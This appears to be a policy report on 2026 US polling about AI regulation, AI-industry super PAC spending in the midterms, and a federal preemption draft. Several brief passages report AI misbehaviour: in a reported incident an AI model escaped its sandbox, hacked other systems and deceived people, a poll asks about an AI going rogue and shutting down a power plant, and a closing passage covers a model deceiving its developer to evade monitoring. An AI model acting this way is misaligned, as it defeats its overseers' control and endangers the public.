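These effects look smaller than ordinary poll margins partly because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs, so purpose could not decide those choices. When the purposes differed, the figures imply that respondents chose safety about 61% of the time overall, and Americans about 65%.

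People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, favored safety more strongly. Left-right ideology made little difference. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 respondents who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these advantages, though they had not planned this comparison in advance. The effect of a safety purpose was 8.5 points smaller in the advantaged group. Legislators tend to resemble that group, so they may care less about safety, relative to innovation, than the people they represent.

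The experiment is an imperfect guide to AI bills. Every proposal was a regulation, so respondents could not choose to leave AI unregulated. "Safety" covered AI's harms in workplaces, policing and warfare, such as lost jobs, bias and weapons with little human oversight. Respondents did not consider a frontier model that evades its developer's control. About 39% of them failed an attention check, although the results were slightly stronger among those who passed.

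### How the alternative changes the answer

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which favors stricter oversight, reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from June 2026. Support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings.

Support was 78% when the only alternative was no regulation, with users alone responsible for any illegal activity. It was 59% for government tests of the most advanced models for national security risks, after respondents read critics' warnings that testing could slow American AI and give government too much influence over private companies. The eight questions differed in policy as well as wording, so the 19-point range does not measure the effect of wording alone.

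AIPI's questions about data centers come closer, because the option to ban new ones locally had the same wording each time.

| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Ban local data centers, or allow them with no AI rules | 57% ban, 21% allow | 22% |
| Ban local data centers, or allow them with AI guardrails | 38% ban, 47% allow | 15% |
| Allow them with AI guardrails, or with no AI rules | 73% guardrails, 6% no rules | 20% |

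Support for the ban fell by 19 points when guardrails became the alternative. Many voters who chose the ban in the first question apparently wanted rules, and the ban was the only alternative to having none. The guardrails included job retraining as well as safety and transparency rules, so the answers do not show which of these attracted people.

A question about a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems gave a similar result. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%, so campaigners on either side could quote the poll accurately.

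Legislators face the same effect, as when Colorado's members could reject a lighter AI law in 2026 only by keeping a stricter one.

Some of the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) highest figures come from questions that gave only one side. *AI Toplines* (2026), which has the full wording, reports that 84% agreed with a statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it. Respondents had to accept or reject both claims together and read no argument against either. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In the same format, 86% supported a guaranteed "off switch". When AIPI asked about shared international safety standards and gave arguments on both sides, including loss of human control as a reason in favor, support was 55%.

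### Who should make the rules

Sponsors' interests are easiest to see in polls on whether states or the federal government should regulate AI. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, wants one national policy. AIPI and Common Sense Media, which fought the 2025 moratorium, have both published polls showing public opposition to blocking state laws.

The results below come from TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), and AIPI.

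| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet, June 2025 | One national policy, or 50 states each mandating their own | 71% national, 29% states |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Whether Congress should leave state AI laws alone, because blocking them could weaken protections for children | 70% say it should |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Federal or state governments should take the lead | 52% federal, 15% state, 33% not sure |
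| AIPI, June 2026 | Bar states from regulating, let them regulate until Congress acts, or let them set their own rules | 16% bar, 50% until Congress acts, 20% own rules, 14% not sure |

TechNet gave respondents no middle option and no way to say they were unsure. It then asked nine more questions, most of which presented state laws as burdensome to startups, risky for security or helpful to China. When it repeated the original question, support for a national policy rose only from 71% to 76%. The one-sided arguments therefore mattered less than the choice between one national policy and fifty state policies. TechNet put the higher figure in the headline of its press release, *76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025).

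Half of AIPI's respondents chose the middle option, and either side can count them as supporters. AIPI adds them to the 20% who want states to set their own rules and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could add them to the 16% and say that 66% would accept federal law in place of state law. The poll is therefore good evidence against a moratorium with no federal rules, but weak evidence against preemption that comes with federal rules.

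A third of respondents said they were unsure when Annenberg gave them that option. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll split almost evenly among the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%) as the best overseer. Many people probably have no settled view on federalism and answer according to the options they are given.

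### The China argument

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about AI regulation in a question that mentioned the risk of falling behind China. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority wanted stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though they were less favorable than Democrats.

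Fox News polls, which have a more neutral sponsor, give similar results. A Democratic and a Republican firm conduct them together, drawing respondents at random from voter files rather than from volunteer online panels. In December 2025, about eight in ten voters preferred developing AI carefully to developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 80% said regulation should put protecting the public interest first, while 19% said promoting innovation. Republicans chose the public interest almost as often as Democrats (77% and 83%). The difference between age groups was larger, with 66% of voters under 30 choosing it, compared with 88% of those 65 and over.

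The 80% is well above the 65% that the conjoint experiment implies for Americans. "Protecting the public interest" is hard to oppose, since someone who thinks innovation serves the public can choose it too. The conjoint respondents also had two other features to consider, and inattentive respondents would have pulled the result toward 50%.

Still, 70% of respondents in TechNet's poll were concerned that China could win the AI race, and an earlier Change Research survey found majority support for keeping America's lead. But this concern seems to matter little to voters compared with others. *Proceed with Caution*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, found that economic competition with China ranked last among voters' concerns. The Rainey Center tested eight arguments in favor of data centers and found that arguments about taxes, jobs and inflation persuaded voters more than those about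 geopolitics.

Safety arguments are harder to make for military uses, because restraint could directly help an enemy. The University of Maryland gave survey respondents arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, including the objection that enemies who used them would gain an advantage. The arguments for a ban, including the risk of such weapons getting out of control, did better, and 74% favored the treaty.

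### The liberty framing

None of these polls asked whether government should be free to restrict people's use of computers. AIPI offered "freedom to innovate" once, as a goal for AI developers, and only 17% chose it over keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies. A supporter of a right to compute could want both goals, and would care about users' freedom as much as developers'.

The closest tests come from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group. FIRE's *Voters want AI political speech protected* (2025) reports that 77% of voters thought free speech should be government's main priority in AI laws. But 74% also thought it more important to protect people from misinformation than to protect free speech, so at least half of respondents must have agreed with both. When asked to choose, 47% chose protecting free speech in politics and 37% chose stopping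 deceptive content.

A later poll, FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), found the same mixture of worries. Seventy-two percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about everyday use of AI, and the same share were as concerned about government regulating human expression that uses AI. The liberty framing can therefore compete with the safety framing when a law restricts political speech. The poll is weak evidence about laws on data centers or frontier models, where most people would not see their own speech at stake.

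General distrust of government may help opponents of regulation less than it once did. In 2019, 58% of voters told Fox News that big government was the greater threat to the country's future, while 35% named big technology companies. By June 2026, 47% named big government and 52% named big technology companies, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, or VPA (2023), found that after hearing a "big government" objection, 62% of Americans still wanted government to have its own AI experts instead of relying on consultants and technology companies.

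Constitutional language can also support regulation. In a poll for the free-market Heartland Institute, 77% of likely voters favored a law requiring companies to design AI that protects constitutional rights such as free speech and religious expression, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence*. This is the rights framing despite the constitutional wording, because the law would restrict companies.

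### Quotations and candidates

In a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, tested quotations from public figures on voters without naming the speakers (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*).

| Speaker | Argument | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
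| Sen. Josh Hawley | AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" | 44% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will speed up scientific progress and improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, then White House AI adviser | Remove red tape so that American companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Andreessen's statement divided people most, with 31% disagreeing. But the quotations differ in tone and subject as well as framing, and few people would object to moral discernment. The table is therefore better evidence that grand praise of AI does poorly with the public than that any one argument against AI does well.

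Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment in which they told each respondent about a candidate whose party (Republican or Democratic) and position were chosen at random. The position was making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Respondents then said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

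Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where President Trump had done best in 2024, including among Republican-leaning voters. In the states where Trump had done worst, Republican-leaning voters favored Republicans who supported preemption. This pattern fits with many Republican governors' opposition to the moratorium. But people are bad at predicting their own votes. Also, only the liability position mentioned children, so the experiment cannot separate support for liability from concern for children.

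Seventy percent of voters supported major fines for a company whose AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% supported them if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43% wanted fines for wrong study help. On the alignment concern, voters were as willing to punish a company for a specific loss of control as for harm to a child, at least when they did not have to judge how likely the loss of control was.

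### A real incident in focus groups

The main problem for Engagious, a research firm that tested messages in the summer of 2026, was whether people find such an accident plausible. It ran dial tests, in which participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The results appear in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

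In the first round, in late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox," a closed test environment, then hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed the future risks as fearmongering.

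Listeners have to trust an executive who profits from the technology when they hear his or her warning, whereas they can judge an incident for themselves. That would explain the difference, but the tests do not establish it. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber, adding one that AI is dehumanizing, and acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction. Focus groups are small, usually about ten people, and participants hear one another's reactions. The summary gives no group sizes, scores or sponsor. A proper test would randomly assign people in a large sample to one of the two versions, as Hoes and Gilardi did with news stories about existential risk.

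Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants in the first round supported six proposed policies, including government testing, incident reports, a "kill switch" and state laws if Congress does nothing. Advocates may therefore not need to convince people of catastrophic risk to win support for measures that would reduce it. Conservatives accepted regulation "grudgingly" and preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of these men favored a binding international agreement.

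Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script opposing regulation, and it did poorly. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, and did not accept that AI would solve its own energy problem. But Engagious calls the arguments weak, and industry campaigners might have written a better script. The promises are also arguments about innovation, so their failure does not show how conservatives would respond to an argument about liberty.

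### Why large majorities may not move legislators

Toscano and Stone surveyed large samples in Florida and Utah and found that support in both states for making AI companies liable for harms to children was close to the national level of about 80%. But within months, the Houses in both states shelved AI bills that included protections for children, after the White House opposed them.

Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, which makes public support for AI safety bills easier to ignore. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 80% favor a safety bill and 20% oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 6% of the opponents would change their vote over it, a legislator who backs the bill gains 800 votes and loses 1,200. These percentages are hypothetical, because real figures for AI bills are not available. Data centers are probably the most visible AI issue, but Napolitan News Service's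 *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (May 2026) found that only 26% of registered voters called candidates' views on them very important to their vote.

The strength of support also differs among safety issues. In Third Way's poll, 84% supported standards for the most powerful AI models and 83% supported standards for children's chatbots, but strong support was 58% for the model standards and 70% for the chatbot standards. A legislator with time for one AI bill has a reason to choose chatbots, as many did in 2026. Opinion also seems to move faster on things people can see. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to local data centers rose 12 points to 61% between early spring and summer 2026, while the share saying government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about two-thirds.

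Majorities this broad also leave legislators free to choose a weak bill, because voters who want "guardrails" have not said whether a company should have to pass a safety test or only publish a plan. A governor who signs a law like California's SB 53 can reasonably claim to have given these voters what they asked for. It is also unclear who voters think should be responsible for safety. AIPI found that they preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. But in Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), 43% of respondents said companies should be primarily responsible for AI safety, while 28% chose the government and 26% an independent body.

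Public opinion also changes too slowly to explain some votes, such as the Senate's swing within hours to 99–1 against the moratorium.

Primary voters may be more likely than the average voter to want AI regulated. Verasight, which checked its 2,840 respondents against voter files, found that 57% wanted significant government regulation of AI. Among those who had voted in a 2024 primary, the figure was 71%. Primary voters decide nominations, so an incumbent in a safe seat has more reason to listen to them than to the general public.

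These opinions have also faced little organized opposition. Survey respondents usually read a sentence or two against regulation, while voters in a contested race may see the same advertisement for weeks. Daron Shaw, the Republican member of Fox News's polling team, said in June 2026 that attitudes about AI regulation "remain fluid."

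## Election spending by groups for and against AI regulation

The 2026 midterm elections were the first in which groups funded by the AI industry spent heavily on candidates. Two rival networks supplied most of the money, one favoring lighter AI regulation and the other stricter. Their advertisements seldom made arguments about AI, so the contest did little to test those arguments on voters.

### The two networks

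A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited amounts of money from individuals, companies and unions and spend it on ads for or against candidates. It may not give money to a candidate or coordinate its ads with the candidate's campaign. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but "social welfare" nonprofits don't have to. If such a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the public may learn only the nonprofit's name.

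| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Super PAC that funds other super PACs | Nonprofit, Public First Action, tied to three super PACs |
| Best-known backers | OpenAI president Greg Brockman, investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Position | Light regulation under one national standard | Stronger safeguards, with state laws kept unless Congress passes its own |
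| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future has received $125 million from Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and has now given $40 million in all. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that the money could not go toward elections. That restriction may have had little effect, because a gift that pays for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns.

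CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that both networks accept some safeguards and differ mainly over preemption. But Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, said preemption would be natural alongside a "comprehensive federal approach." Leading the Future supported New York's RAISE Act after the governor weakened it.

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million as of November 6, according to the FEC filings used in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups favoring stricter rules spent more on candidates than groups favoring lighter rules, $44.4 million compared with $27.9 million. Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Neither total is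 final, since the groups had until December 3 to file their post-election reports.

The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big had sent over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). If the complaint is right, the groups' filings don't show who ultimately received the payments.

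### What the advertisements were about

Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the networks' ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded a Utah ad praising a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas ad praising a Republican "MAGA warrior," Chris Gober. Public First's super PACs likewise ran ads friendly or hostile to President Trump, depending on the voters they wanted to reach.

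Early in the campaign, NBC News found that both networks were running ads about immigration enforcement, Trump and health care. Some ads alluded to the innovation argument. The Texas Tribune reports that Gober's ad mentioned technology investment in Texas to "defeat China," and that an ad for another Texas Republican, Jessica Steinmann, promised to "promote and advance American innovation." Neither ad indicated that the candidate had a position on AI regulation.

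A smaller group, Alliance for a Better Future, was more direct. It ran an ad in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). The Republican it supported, Sen. Roger Marshall, lost, but AI groups spent only $81,000 on the race, too little to show whether the argument helped or hurt him.

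Candidates were more willing to talk about technology. According to a count published by MPR News (2026), the number of campaign ads mentioning data centers rose from 62 in June to about 164 in August. Democrats ran 127 such ads and Republicans 67. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the industry, found ads about "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress or governor between July and the end of October (*The AI Election*, 2026). It counted 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones.

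Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test their messages before paying to air them, so the spread of these ads shows that the message works. The spread is better evidence that campaign staff believed the message would work. Tech Oversight's search terms included "data center," "big tech" and "surveillance," but its published list does not include "artificial intelligence." An ad that blamed a data center for higher electricity bills would therefore count, even if it made no safety argument about AI models or rights argument about discrimination. The most common themes in the ads were the cost of living and corruption.

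### The race for New York's 12th district

The networks fought each other hardest in Manhattan's June 2026 Democratic primary to succeed Rep. Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future had chosen Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target. CNBC attributes the choice largely to his support for a stricter version of the act than the governor eventually accepted.

The attack ads concerned immigration. Bores had worked for Palantir, a data company with contracts from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and Think Big said in an ad that his "tech company works for ICE." Bores said he had left because he opposed that work. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale supported Leading the Future. Jobs and Democracy replied with ads about "right-wing billionaires" trying to buy the seat, NBC News reports.

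Super PACs favoring AI safety spent $19 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Stan attributes about $15 million of the support to Public First, so allied groups presumably supplied the rest. Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second and Jack Schlossberg a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

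Leading the Future helped defeat its target, but the winner, Lasher, also supported AI regulation. He had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Since both leading candidates wanted AI regulation, the result does not show that voters rejected it.

Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the attacks had backfired. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes a milder claim from Bores, that the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI." Both explanations are possible, but Bores also had $19 million of favorable advertising, more than twice what Leading the Future spent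 against him. His rise in the polls could have come from those ads or from voters getting to know him. Polls taken after the first attacks but before the first supportive ads would help separate these causes.

Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, considered the result a disappointment for Public First, which had wanted to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion." He also noted that Lasher had been expected to win. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent heavily on the race, putting $10 million behind Lasher. When Axios asked about the outcome, Leading the Future said only that it would keep supporting candidates who favored a national framework.

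### November's results

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and flipped more than 40 House seats. That swing makes it hard to attribute much of the result to either network's money or arguments.

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. Estimates range from $3.2 million in the filings Gage used to $4.8 million in press reports. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Two Republican House candidates the network supported, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost, although the network spent its money for Buckhout on her primary.

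The Democrats that Public First backed won. They included Scott Wiener, who sponsored California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and won a House seat in San Francisco. Most of the Republicans it backed lost. The main exception was Sen. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

Gage names 13 general-election candidates whom the two networks had supported at some stage. Sorting them by party shows how little the network mattered.

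| Network | Democrats | Won | Republicans | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Public First | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 8 | 1 |

Public First's candidates won five of nine races and Leading the Future's won one of four. These results are weak evidence that the safety framing succeeded, because party alone would have predicted 12 of the 13, with Democrats winning and Republicans losing. In one Florida district, Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer. The list of 13 is incomplete and omits Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

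Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against candidates they associated with the AI industry. Gage reports that all 11 of their general-election targets lost, counting Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans in a Democratic year. The tenth, Rep. Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so a national swing toward his party cannot explain his defeat, but one race is weak evidence that the groups' opposition made a difference.

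Voters' views were clearer on data centers, where 40 of 41 local ballot measures went against the industry. Each measure concerned a single question, unlike a vote for a candidate. But whether a town should host a large building that uses a lot of electricity is a different question from whether a developer should have to test a model.

How much AI mattered to voters overall is disputed. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. Both claims can be true, because the poll put AI and data centers together, and a Democrat who disliked data centers could call them a major factor even after voting for the same party as always.

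### Why win rates mislead

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters, according to CNBC. Public First had won all of its races except the Bores race.

Suppose a network supports 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and four who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money has no effect, it should expect to win 21 of the 24 races, or 88%. Suppose a second network supports ten underdogs, and its money doubles each one's chance of winning from 20% to 40%. It should still expect to win only four of the ten races.

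In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) calls the first approach a "back the winners" strategy and traces it to the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024, 27 of the 39 candidates endorsed by the industry group Stand With Crypto had at least a 90% chance of winning. White found that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs in 2026 won every race they were sure to win, but most of the super PACs' money in competitive races went to losers. Her totals combine the two industries, and crypto groups spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, so they are weak evidence about AI groups by themselves.

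Even counting only close races has a drawback, because a seat that is safe in November may have had a close primary. The Texas Tribune reports that American Mission spent about $747,000 on Gober's primary campaign and accounted for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf. In a crowded race for an open seat, spending on that scale could decide who goes to Congress. But Gober and Steinmann had other advantages with Republican voters. Gober had been the chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, and Trump had endorsed Steinmann, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

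### Whether the money changes what legislators do

Super PACs could influence Congress without changing voters' views on AI, because legislators know who paid for an ad even when viewers do not. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably listen to an industry that spends heavily and "may be afraid of making them angry." Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the groups wanted "to elect kindred spirits" rather than change anyone's position.

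Kovacevich's view is closer to Vandewalker's. He described the spending as partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future warns them that they may become targets if they regulate without the industry's input, and Public First promises to support them if they lead on regulation.

There is little direct evidence that election spending has deterred politicians from supporting AI regulation. *The Influence Machine*, a Substack article, cites a post on the forum LessWrong in which policy contacts in Washington said that members of Congress were being advised against pro-safety positions. This account is third-hand and does not show whether members followed the advice. Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act four months after Leading the Future launched. The timing is consistent with deterrence, but she had a reason unrelated to election spending, which was to match California's law.

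The spending did not deter some politicians. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, criticized AI super PACs during his campaign and won his race for the state Senate. Lasher promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. But outspoken candidates don't show whether the spending deterred others, because a legislator who fears it doesn't introduce a bill.

Leading the Future also became more cautious. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, Sledge found. Observers told him the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. Stan reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But a legislator who faces reelection in 2028 may worry about the unspent money, and Leading the Future says it will be active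 then.

Votes in the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will allow better tests. Because Leading the Future picks candidates who already agree with it, its money may not be the cause if the members it supported vote for preemption more often than others in their party. Researchers could instead compare members who narrowly won a primary with the network's help and members who narrowly beat its candidates. Luck partly decides very close races, so a consistent difference in how the two groups later vote would be evidence that the network had changed Congress by affecting who was elected. So far there have been too few such races to make this comparison.

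Testing for deterrence requires a different comparison, among members who received no money from either network. If the attack on Bores frightened them, they should have become less likely to cosponsor frontier-safety bills afterward, while their support for other technology bills, such as those on children's privacy, stayed the same. Successive drafts of a bill and records of lobbyists' meetings could show whether sponsors removed requirements after a warning.

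Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after November and predicts a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027. The Democrats' new majorities would make such a law easier to pass even if members feared the super PACs as much as before.

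## Safety provisions combined with limits on regulation

Leading the Future and Public First could both accept a national AI law that overrides some state laws, but they disagree about how much regulation Congress should provide in return. In 2026, members of Congress began negotiating that exchange in bill text.

Opponents sometimes dismiss a bill that combines safety provisions with limits on regulation as "safety as cover," meaning that its sponsors use safety language or weak safety provisions to win support for a measure that reduces regulation overall. The charge concerns both the bill's effect and its sponsors' motives for invoking safety. Readers can judge the effect from the text, but they need other evidence, such as earlier drafts or private messages, to judge the motives. The charge is wrong if the bill adds strong duties and blocks only a few weak state laws, even if its sponsors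 care only about preemption.

### Five checks on a text

Five questions help to show whether a bill would leave AI more or less regulated:

- **Is the federal rule a floor or a ceiling?** A floor can only add protection, but a ceiling can remove it wherever a state has already gone further or was about to.
- **How broad are the blocked state laws compared with the federal duties?** In an even trade, Congress replaces state rules on a subject with federal rules on the same subject. If it blocks state laws on ten subjects and regulates one, the other nine lose protection.
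- **How long does each part last?** A temporary ceiling with permanent duties is a much better bargain for safety than the reverse.
- **Who enforces the duties, and with what money?** A duty that nobody checks may change little.
- **What does the savings clause protect?** A clause can name a popular subject, such as children, and still leave most laws on that subject open to challenge.

The duty that Montana's right-to-compute act places on infrastructure operators is hard to enforce because the act provides for no inspection or penalty. The 2025 moratorium had the narrowest safety provisions, since it exempted some state laws but added no federal safety duties.

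### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan had favored stricter oversight. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Trahan wrote that she joined him because of Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

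The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte describes the main safety duties, which apply to "large frontier developers," companies with more than $500 million in revenue that have trained a frontier model. A company would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. It would have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It would also have to hire a licensed auditor, which the draft calls an independent verification organization.

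In exchange, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still regulate how people use AI.

### The sponsors' case

Trahan argued that the draft would take the best state safety rules and apply them nationwide. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize." State attorneys general could receive the companies' confidential reports and sue over violations, so an administration that lost interest in the rules could not stop their enforcement by itself.

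Republican supporters put more weight on innovation and federalism. In a statement published with *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Rep. Erin Houchin of Indiana warned that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would put the country behind China. The sponsors could therefore present the same text to Democrats as a safety bill and to Republicans as relief from state regulation.

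The audit requirement is the strongest evidence that the safety provisions were more than cover for the limits on regulation. Illinois's auditors will check only compliance, but under the federal draft, auditors would also have judged whether a company's framework could adequately control catastrophic risk. Bullock, a legal researcher who works on AI risk, adds that the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards for the frameworks. He contrasts this with California, where xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory document that the state has no realistic way to reject.

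Bullock also thinks the federal government needs practice. Regulating a dangerous model may one day require technical staff and legal powers that no state has, and an agency cannot acquire these in a few weeks. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which effectively forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock objects that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes, whether or not their decision was right.

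### Applying the checks

The federal draft would have barred states from setting stricter rules on model development than its own. Some residents would have lost protection immediately. New York and Illinois, for example, require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours, while the draft would have allowed 15 days in most cases. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text made no distinction between "federalizing" a state law and preempting it. Either way, the state could no longer enforce its own version.

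**Breadth.** The ceiling covered the development of any AI model, while most of the federal duties covered only frontier models. "Development" included choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding before release whether it was safe enough. The table compares some of the laws at risk with what the draft offered instead. Trahan's office named the first three, and Bullock considers the last two almost certain to be overridden.

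| State law | What it requires | What the draft offered instead |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Frontier safety frameworks and incident reports, with audits in Illinois | Similar duties nationwide, with licensed auditors |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of any size publish summaries of their training data | Transparency reports from frontier developers, and a pilot template for documenting models |
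| California SB 942 (part) | Large AI companies mark generated images, audio and video | Voluntary standards |
| Texas HB 149 (part) | Nobody may develop AI in order to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes | No matching duty on developers |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice and explanation of decisions made with AI | No matching duty |

Colorado is the most doubtful entry because most of that law's duties fall on companies that use AI to make decisions, and the draft left states free to regulate use. The first row is the only one where the federal duties clearly matched what the states would lose.

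The exchange was uneven even for frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with state law, notes that the draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while the state laws set no such minimum for their basic duties. For three years, therefore, neither federal nor state frontier rules would have applied to a well-funded startup that trained an extremely capable model while it had little revenue.

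The draft was also mixed on alignment. It would have required companies to report critical incidents even if nobody was hurt, an improvement on the loss-of-control rule in California's SB 53. But its definition of a critical incident left out a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, which SB 53 covers.

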